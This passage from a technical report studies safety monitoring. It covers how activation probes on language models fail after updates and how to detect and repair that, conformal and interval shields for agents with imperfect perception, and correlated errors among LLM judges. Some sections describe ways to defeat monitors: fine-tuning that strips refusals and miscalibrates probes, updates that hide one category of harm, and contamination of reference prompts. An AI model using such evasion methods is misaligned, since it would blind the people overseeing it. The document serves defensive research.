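Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and spread of the benign scores account for the change. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

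and counts how many of the results reach the threshold. Across several layers of the nine later updates, the answer was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cells. Among the 22 cells where the rate had clearly moved, it was within that factor in 17, while a version that ignored the change in spread managed only 9. The model uses scores from after the update, so it explains a change and cannot forecast one.

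### Why most of the failures were over-flagging

All ten probes that failed closed caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised many more false alarms, possibly because chat and safety training moves ordinary prompts towards the "harmful" side of the probe. To test this, Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. Fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate five to six times as far from its target as fine-tuning on general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale.

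In both versions, the average benign prompt moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but it moved a long way. After 25 training steps on the safety data, the shift was 51 units long, with about 2.1 units along the probe's direction. The general fine-tune moved benign prompts 29 units, with only about 0.04 along that direction. The damage was greatest after 25 steps, the shortest run.

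The ratio of ten cases that failed closed to one that failed open may not hold in other settings. Eight of the ten came from the first half of the study, in which every update started from a base model and both models received plain text without chat formatting. In the second half, two of nine cases failed closed and one failed open. Both the kind of update and the prompt format changed between the halves, so the study can't separate their effects. A further test on the second half used the hidden state at the last position instead of the average over the user's message, and chose the layer again. In that test, none of the nine cases failed closed, and two failed open that had not done so before.

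The target false-positive rate also matters. With a threshold set for 5%, five of the 18 cases failed closed and one failed open.

### When false alarms disable oversight

Over-flagging is often easy to notice, because an operator who watches the flag rate will see a fifteenfold rise on the day of the update. If the probe instead fails open, the operator may mistake the drop in flags for an improvement.

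False alarms can still disable a check that has limited capacity. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can examine 10,500 flags. At the rates for the first Mistral update, the probe flags about 10,100 harmless requests and 40 harmful ones on the old model, and the reviewers can examine them all. On the new model, it flags about 151,000 harmless requests and 79 harmful ones. If the reviewers pick at random, they examine 7% of the flags and find five or six harmful requests. The system therefore catches over 80% fewer harmful requests than before the update, even though the probe flags almost twice as many.

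The reviewers would do much better by starting with the highest scores, because the ranking still holds. They would find about 35 harmful requests, close to the original 40. Reviewing in this order in effect changes the threshold.

When a second model examines the flags, it has to examine about fifteen times as many benign requests, but no harmful ones are lost as long as it can keep up. The greater danger may be that the operator reacts to the false alarms by raising the probe's threshold by guesswork or switching the probe off. Uber's engineers similarly held back emergency braking for one second because they feared false alarms.

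False alarms also affect some users more than others. At one middle layer of the Mistral model, the probe went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts to flagging 48%. A security researcher or a nurse would notice such a change long before the average user.

### Checks after an update

An operator can run several checks on a new model without labelling any new prompts. Shire and Kim compared them on 156 cells, one for each tested layer in the first half of their study. On average, about 103 of the cells were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

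| Check | Damaged cells it flags | Undamaged cells it clears |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy estimate from the probe's confidence | 47.9% | over 89.8% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

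The AUROC rule, which Shire and Kim built from Duan's criteria, misses almost all harmful updates because AUROC does not depend on the probe's threshold. The general test flags nearly half the harmless updates because it also detects changes unrelated to the threshold. Comparing the hidden states of the two models directly was not reliable either. On one standard measure, where 1 means identical structure, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 scored at least 0.99 at every layer, yet updating from one to the other tripled the false-positive rate.

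The two checks in between are practical. For the estimated rate, the operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and computes

G = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The check flags the update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, a fall of 0.5 in every score gives G = 0.24%/1% = 0.24, so the check fires. The direct count is simpler but noisy, because a 1% rate leaves only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts above the threshold, and chance alone often changes that number by three or more.

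Both checks use only benign prompts. If only the scores on harmful prompts fall by 0.4, as in the last row of the worked example, G stays at 1 and neither check raises an alert, although the detection rate has dropped from 75% to 61%. The operator needs labelled harmful prompts from before the update to find this failure.

Duan offers a statistical model for deciding which probes to examine first. It predicts the fall in a probe's AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original quality. On a family of updates absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so the method may well give low priority to a probe whose threshold is about to fail.

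### Repairing the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to choose a new threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets T so that 1% of them score at or above it. In the first half of Shire and Kim's study, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Choosing the threshold takes one pass of about 1,000 prompts and no new labels. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold, and the prompts must resemble the traffic for which the target was set.

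Setting a new threshold after an update does not restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After it, the probe caught 79% with the old threshold and 35% with a new one. The drop from 40% to 35% reflects a loss of separation near the threshold, which the small change in AUROC hardly showed.

An operator who hasn't kept any benign prompts might set the threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as before. This works only if the share of harmful requests stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the new threshold caught between 21% and 32% of harmful prompts, because it had moved up to keep the number of flags constant. A wave of attacks during the update would make the monitor less sensitive.

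### Realignment

Realignment changes the hidden states instead of the threshold. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new hidden states into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then computes

s = w·(Ah) + b

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The probe was still good enough without it in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. For the personal-information monitor, AUROC returned to about 0.86, its level before the update. Matching the prompts at random eliminated the benefit, which is good evidence that the matrix recovered a real correspondence between the two models.

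A repair counted as successful in that study if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. A probe can pass this test even if its threshold is still wrong. Shire and Kim applied realignment to 27 cases, including nine of their own fine-tunes, and kept the old threshold. When they fitted the matrix by a form of regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. An operator may therefore need to set a new threshold as well as realign the probe.

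If the labelled training prompts still exist, training a new probe is usually simpler. It is harder to notice that the old one needs replacing. Shire and Kim assume that an operator leaves the probe and threshold alone when the model changes, but they don't claim that any particular company does this.

### Hostile updates and contaminated reference data

The people who produce an update can also damage a probe on purpose. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Probes from the original models still separated harmful from benign prompts, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.995, but at their original thresholds their accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases. Choosing a new threshold from benign prompts helped only in some cases. A single update thus weakened both the model's refusals and the probe, making it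 a common cause of failure for two barriers that look separate.

A more careful attacker would keep the overall figures unchanged and hide one category of harm. Shire and Kim tested this with three categories. For one, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm. A check on held-out harmful prompts from each category flagged all three successes, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

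The repairs also make the monitor vulnerable to contamination of the stored prompts. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on only the few highest scores in the reference set, so a little contamination has a large effect. When 1% of the supposedly benign prompts were harmful ones with high scores, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The false-positive rate would look excellent even though the monitor would miss nearly all harmful prompts. Realignment was much less sensitive to the same contamination because it fits a matrix to all the prompts together. An operator who plans to re-set thresholds should protect the reference set as carefully as the probe.

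Training a model to score well on its monitor can also make a frozen probe unreliable, even without hostile intent. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) therefore compares frozen probes with probes that developers refit as the model changes.

### Portable probes

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by building probes that transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026) uses a few hundred shared reference prompts, called anchors, and describes each new prompt by the angles between its hidden states and those of the anchors. Two models with quite different internal coordinates may still place a prompt near the same anchors.

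After ordinary fine-tuning, the anchored probes lost less AUROC than standard ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard probes for unsafe XSTest prompts lost between 4.8 and 8.1 points, and the anchored probes lost between 0.1 and 1.2. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, standard probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2. For the best version of the method, also passing the anchors through the updated model, so that both sides of the comparison moved together, made little difference or made the results worse.

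Moving a probe to an entirely different model reduces its performance more. In detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts, a probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.949, and one transferred from another model had 0.864. The transferred probe therefore kept about 81% of the other probe's margin over chance, which is 0.5. Losses were larger at low false-positive rates. In a related safety test, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76%.

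Transfer can also fail when the new model's activations contain the information. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An operator with no labels for the new model would have no direct way to discover the failure.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found in November that a simpler method transfers probes better than the anchor method. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and fitted a rotation from one set of hidden states to the other, much as in realignment. Across 30 pairs of models, the median AUROC of the transferred probes was 0.11 to 0.19 higher than with the anchor method. More flexible mappings fitted the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well, because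 they stretched and shrank the directions the probes relied on. A good fit on the reference sentences is therefore poor evidence that a probe still works on the new model.

The rotation worked better for properties of the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful, than for properties of the model's own behaviour. A probe for whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the two models changed their answers on different questions.

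Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model if the original labelled texts are available, and transferring the old probe only if those texts have been deleted or cannot be shared. A transferred probe still needs a new threshold. Setting it on benign prompts from a different dataset produced too many false alarms, so the operator needs benign examples from the traffic that the probe will monitor.

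## Checks that allow for translator error

A rule that receives only "no pedestrian" cannot allow for the chance that the translator is wrong. If the translator instead outputs every state it can't rule out, the rule can require a response that is safe in all of them. Researchers have built several checks that work this way, some with proofs. The proofs allow for some translator errors, but they assume that the data engineers used to measure those errors resembles the data the translator receives in use.

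### Conformal prediction

A neural network usually gives each possible answer a probability, but these numbers may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction turns them into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. It needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that the network did not see in training.

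Suppose a network estimates the position of a taxiing aeroplane from camera images. The engineers have n = 19 calibration images and accept an error rate of α = 0.1.

1. They give each calibration image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true position. A high score means the network was badly wrong.
2. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.85.
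3. For a new image, they include every position to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q = 0.15.

The guarantee is

P(true position is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The new image's true position also has a score, although nobody can compute it without knowing the position. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true position.

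The formal condition is that the 20 images are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The guarantee holds even if the network's scores are random noise, but the sets are then useless, because each is a random collection of positions just large enough to contain the true one often enough.

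The guarantee is also an average over all images. Suppose 5% of images show the plane near the edge of the taxiway, and the set never contains the true position for any of them. If the set contains the true position for 95% of the other images, the average is just over 90% and the guarantee holds, even though the method fails when the plane is in danger. Angelopoulos and Bates cover variants with a separate guarantee for each group or class. These variants need enough calibration images of each.

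Stricter guarantees also need more data. With 19 images and α = 0.01, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the set has to include every position. The smallest calibration set that can support α = 0.01 has 99 images.

### A shield that uses the whole set

The original shielding theorem assumed correct labels. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) adapt this kind of shield to a network that makes mistakes.

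They first compute σ(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking the action, assuming the best possible choices from then on. With perfect perception, the shield allows an action if σ(s, a) is at most a limit λ. The conformal shield applies the same test to every state in the predicted set C:

allowed(C) = all actions a with σ(s, a) ≤ λ for every s in C

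A three-state example can use the dynamics from their taxiing model, in which the plane carries out the chosen steering command 90% of the time. Wind or a faulty actuator produces each of the other two commands 5% of the time. The table gives the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far in the next step.

| State | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right | Allowed if λ = 0.2 |
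|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left, pointing left | 95% | 95% | 10% | right |
| On the centreline, pointing straight | 0% | 0% | 0% | all three |
| Far right, pointing right | 10% | 95% | 95% | left |

Suppose the network gives "centreline" a probability of 0.70, "far left" 0.25 and "far right" 0.05. A shield that used only the most likely state would allow all three actions. If the plane is actually far left, going straight would fail 95% of the time. With the cutoff of 0.15 from the calibration example, the set contains "centreline" and "far left", so the conformal shield allows only steering right, which is acceptable in both states.

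If the engineers want the set to contain the true state 95% of the time, k rises to 19 with 19 calibration images, which selects the highest score. If that score is 0.97, the set includes every state with a probability of at least 0.03, which is all three. No action is acceptable in all three states, so the shield blocks every action.

### From one step to fifty

For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over a whole run. If every action passes the test with limit λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

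1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.01, the bound on the risk is about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.39 after 50 and 0.87 after 200. To keep the bound at 1% over 50 steps, the engineers would need a λ of about 0.0002. The bound can't be improved in general, because the risk reaches it exactly in a simple two-state system. It assumes that the plane starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck.

The theorem does not directly apply to a network that makes mistakes. Its proof requires each action to pass the test in the true state, and the conformal shield ensures this only when the set contains the true state. If each set had an independent 1% chance of missing the true state, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps would again be 39%. A miss does not necessarily cause an accident, since an action that is safe in the states in the set may also be safe in the true one.

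But the 1% is in doubt. In the formal account, the calibration images come from a system that has no shield and chooses its actions at random. The shielded plane chooses differently, so it visits positions in different proportions, and its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded system in simulation, collecting new calibration images, rebuilding the shield and repeating. They leave open whether this would secure a guarantee for even a single step, and that guarantee would assume perfect perception afterwards.

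### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aeroplane. They placed the robot at random on a taxiway and collected 5,500 images, using 15% of them for calibration. The network sorted each image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings. A program then computed the probabilities that a run of up to 30 steps would fail, get stuck or finish, based on how often the network produced each set in each state.

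They compared the conformal shield with one that treated the network's best guess as correct. The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure. With 95% sets, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew, the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs. Failures fell at these levels partly because some runs ended early when the shield had blocked every action.

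Getting stuck can be acceptable on a taxiway, where a plane can usually stop and call for help. An empty list of actions is at least a visible warning that the network can't determine the plane's position. A car in fast traffic has fewer safe ways to stop. Some designs provide a fallback instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that handles a bottle and switches to a fallback controller when its planned movements seem likely to cause a spill. A conformal threshold keeps the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill at or below α, again provided that the runs are exchangeable.

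### Intervals on the error rates

A conformal set does not use earlier estimates, and it gives all its members equal weight. If the network has placed the plane on the left for the last ten steps, a sudden "far right" is probably wrong, but the conformal shield gives it as much weight as any other state in the set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses this history. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state directly.

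Scarbro and Mangal's method needs the rate at which the network produces each output in each true state. Suppose the network outputs "centreline" for 5 of 100 images in which the plane is far left. The best estimate of this error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the network never made the mistake in 100 images, the interval would still extend to 3.6%. The method therefore keeps the whole interval for every rate.

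As the plane moves, the shield updates the probability of each state, much like the agents that tracked the state of an automaton, but it carries a range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the plane is left of the centreline with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and is otherwise to the right. The network outputs "left" in 70% to 90% of cases when the plane is on the left and in 20% to 40% when it is on the right. If the network now outputs "left", the lowest possible probability that this is correct is

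(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. Suppose steering right is safe only if the plane is on the left. The shield allows an action if the lowest probability that it is safe reaches a threshold β, so it would block steering right at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would put the probability at 0.73 and allow it.

With a chosen confidence, which depends on the labelled data, the method guarantees that the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the lowest probability that an action which would be allowed with perfect perception keeps the system in its safe states for one more step. For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 36%. In the taxiing simulation at that setting, 66% of runs avoided failure, so the guarantee held but was not very informative.

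### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal simulated a taxiing plane, a robot avoiding obstacles on a grid, a cart balancing a pole, and a vehicle that must avoid obstacles and refuel. The table compares four shields, each at the threshold that gave the fewest failures in 200 runs. The first uses only the network's latest output. The second tracks one probability for each state. The third is the interval shield, and the fourth approximates the interval shield by checking a sample of the possible probabilities. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely.

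| Task | States / possible outputs | Latest output only | Single estimate | Interval shield | Sampled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16 / 16 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 |
| Obstacles | 50 / 3 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 |
| Pole balancing | 82 / 82 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too slow | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 |
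| Refuelling | 344 / 29 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 | too slow | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The interval shield did best on taxiing, where it had fewer failures and more completed runs than the single estimate. On the obstacle task, it prevented two-thirds of the single estimate's failures but blocked many runs that would have finished safely. On the pole-balancing task, tracking history made no practical difference, because each output was almost enough by itself to identify the state.

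The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of shield. On the refuelling task, the shield with no memory completed 97% of runs at a lower threshold, while 3% failed and none got stuck. An operator who could tolerate that failure rate would have little reason to use a more complex shield.

In all four simulations γ was 1, so actions that the shield would allow with perfect perception never led out of the safe states. The failures therefore came from uncertainty about the state. A quarter of the taxiing runs failed even though the check accounted for that uncertainty. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the images often left several positions plausible, and a shield cannot recover information missing from the images.

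They also compared the interval and conformal shields directly, using the simulated taxiing images from the earlier conformal experiment.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% sets | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single estimate, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The strict conformal shield had the lowest failure rate, but it prevented accidents mainly by stopping the plane. About six in seven of the runs that did not get stuck failed. None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft, and the comparison was fairly lenient, because it did not test what happens when the calibration data no longer resemble the data encountered in use.

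### Distances instead of named states

Kapoor and colleagues replace named concepts with distances between embeddings, but they also have to allow for error. In their embedding temporal logic, an engineer supplies reference images of a condition, such as a gripper that is not holding an object. The condition counts as true if a pretrained network places the current camera image within a threshold distance ε of the nearest reference image. Temporal operators then combine these conditions into rules.

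In one of their examples, the threshold is 0.409 and four successive frames are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the reference images. The condition "not grasped" holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object. A rule that the object must never be grasped then raises an alarm.

The threshold ε is set in two ways. The first balances misses against false alarms on labelled runs. The second uses conformal prediction, with a whole run as the unit. It scores each calibration run by the greatest distance in any frame where the condition truly holds, since the condition is hardest to recognise in that frame, and then ranks the runs by score. With 40 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest score. If a new run is exchangeable with these, there is at least a 90% probability that the monitor recognises the condition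 in every frame where it holds.

Because the unit is the whole run, errors can repeat within a run without weakening the guarantee. The interval shield is more vulnerable to repeated errors because it counts each repetition as new evidence, as independent updating did in the gold-mining example.

However, the conformal threshold limits only missed detections, not false ones. That suits a rule such as "never enter the obstacle zone", where a missed detection hides a violation. For "no payment before approval", a looser threshold for "approval" could let more improper payments through by registering approvals that were never given.

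Kapoor and colleagues first tested the logic on a simulated car, whose true position was known. The monitor agreed with the true conditions in over 96% of frames. For reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of true cases detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. For the obstacle zone, where misses matter most, the conformal threshold detected 92% of true cases, slightly fewer than the 94% detected with the other threshold.

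On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the method had an average F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors based on embeddings. On recordings of real robots, it scored 0.813, while a small vision-language model scored 0.390. The method got the order of events right in four of five recordings and failed on one in which different phases of the task had similar embeddings. Five recordings is a small sample, and much stronger vision-language models are now available. The correct answers came from readings of the gripper's position, so a monitor with access to those readings could detect "holding" and "released" without images.

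If the network gives "gripper touching the cup" and "gripper holding the cup" nearly the same embedding, no threshold can separate them, and every rule that depends on the distinction fails. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that a distance is harder to interpret than a named concept.

### When the agent changes its own data

The main objection to all these methods is that they move the single point of failure from the translator to its calibration data. Suppose a taxiing network's sets contain the plane's true position for 99% of images taken near the centreline and 70% of those taken near the edge. If a tenth of the calibration images are from near the edge, the overall rate is 96%. If gusts later keep the plane near the edge 40% of the time, the rate falls to 87%, which affects every check that uses the sets. The rate could also rise, since a good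 shield may keep the plane near the centreline.

For an agent that acts on its predictions, some shift is normal. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) formally defines one such case, in which each new input may depend on all the earlier data while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In principle, engineers can correct for this by weighting the calibration examples. If edge images make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of the images in use, each one counts four times. But this requires knowing how much more often each kind of input occurs in use than in calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to compute, especially for inputs as complex as images, and that this has held back practical use.

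Another option is to adjust the sets during operation, widening them after a miss and narrowing them after a success. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses an adaptive method because its agent's behaviour keeps changing the mix of states and actions. That agent predicts what will happen next and can soon compare the prediction with the outcome, but a translator in use rarely gets such feedback. Adaptive methods also only guarantee an average miss rate over time, so misses can still cluster at a bad moment.

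*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where an agent changes other people's behaviour. A car's plan depends on how far a pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car. Data about people crossing in front of a slow car therefore do not show what they will do when it accelerates.

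Their method starts with a plan that keeps a large distance, for example by leaving room for the pedestrian to stray two metres. The car drives with this plan, records what pedestrians do and computes a new conformal radius. Before changing the plan, the method calculates the most the change could alter a pedestrian's path and adds that to the radius. If the recorded runs give 1.2 metres and the change could add at most 0.3 metres, the new plan allows for 1.5 metres. Simulations with a car and a quadcopter supported the guarantee.

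This repair assumes that the engineers have a safe first plan and know a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a change in the car's movement. It also needs a lot of data. For 95% safety, with 99% confidence that the calibration data were not misleading, the formula gives a finite radius only after the car has recorded more than 900 runs under the current plan. The method doesn't help when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because it deals only with errors in predicting a pedestrian's path.

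The interval shield partly meets the objection because it uses a separate error rate for each state, so it doesn't matter if the plane visits some states more often than they appear in the calibration data. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this from a shift that changes the error rates themselves. Their intervals allow for the limited number of labelled images, but if fog raises an error rate from 5% to 30%, the new rate is far outside an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. The agent's behaviour can also change the error rates when a state covers a range of positions, such as "left of the centreline". A shielded plane may spend most of its time in a part of that range where the network is less accurate.

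Relying on calibration data is still better than assuming that every label is correct. Engineers already know that assumption is false, but they can check whether the calibration conditions match those they expect in use, and recalibrate if they don't. When the network is uncertain in a familiar way, the shield also visibly stops the system in some cases where an error would otherwise go unnoticed. But if unfamiliar images make the network confidently wrong, the sets are small and omit the true state, and the shield allows a dangerous action without warning.

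## Second translators, consistency checks and planted tests

When a network is confidently wrong, engineers need information from outside it to catch the error. They can add a second translator, compare outputs that should agree, or send test events through the system and check whether they trigger an alarm. A second translator helps less the more often it fails at the same time as the existing one.

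### Why separately built translators fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still build translators that miss the same pedestrians, because some pedestrians are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. They wrote about computer programs, but the mathematics applies equally to translators. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built translator fails on input x. If two teams work separately, both of their translators fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system receives, the probability that both fail is

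E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the probability that both translators would fail on an input if their failures were independent, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the translators fail together more often than independent ones would.

Suppose that 2% of images are hard, and that any new translator misses the pedestrian in half of them but never fails on the rest. Each translator then misses 1% of pedestrians. Two translators both miss the same pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of cases, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If one translator fails, the image must be a hard one, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

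The miss rate also depends on the voting rule. If any one of three translators can raise the alarm, the system misses 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.25% of pedestrians. If a majority must agree to raise it, three translators miss half of the hard images, the same as one, and the miss rate stays at 1% however many translators the engineers add. If θ were 0.6 on the hard images, adding translators to a majority vote would raise the miss rate.

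In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the programs' average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

The model gives an average over many possible pairs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Engineers also rarely know θ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that estimating θ for even one input would take many separately built versions.

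### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

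Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared failures, so having the same teachers can't be the only explanation.

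Littlewood and colleagues point out that redundancy still helped, although people have often cited this result as a reason not to use redundant software. On average, a majority vote among three of the programs failed about a tenth as often as a single program, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the method, and several former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with inadequate testing. They conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA's own study of six programs had counted identical faults but never tested independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. They also cited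 a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, whose results also rejected independence. This is Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, but the NASA result is good evidence that classroom programming was not the cause of the correlated failures.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers now often ask language models to judge whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Such a judge is a translator from text to a concept like "correct", and developers may combine several in the hope that they make different mistakes. To measure how much a panel of n judges adds, researchers use the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The panel is then worth about

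n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This figure describes how much the average vote varies by chance, so a panel worth two independent judges may still be more accurate than two of its members.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for hypothetical independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share.

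Kohli also found that the items' difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7% of the shortfall. This doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee's model, because θ in that model would be the difficulty for language models, and items that people find easy may still be hard for them.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of small open models with panels of leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that labelled data for online shops.

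| Panel | Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five open models | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
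| Configurations of models and prompts | *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models came from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found that more capable models tend to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

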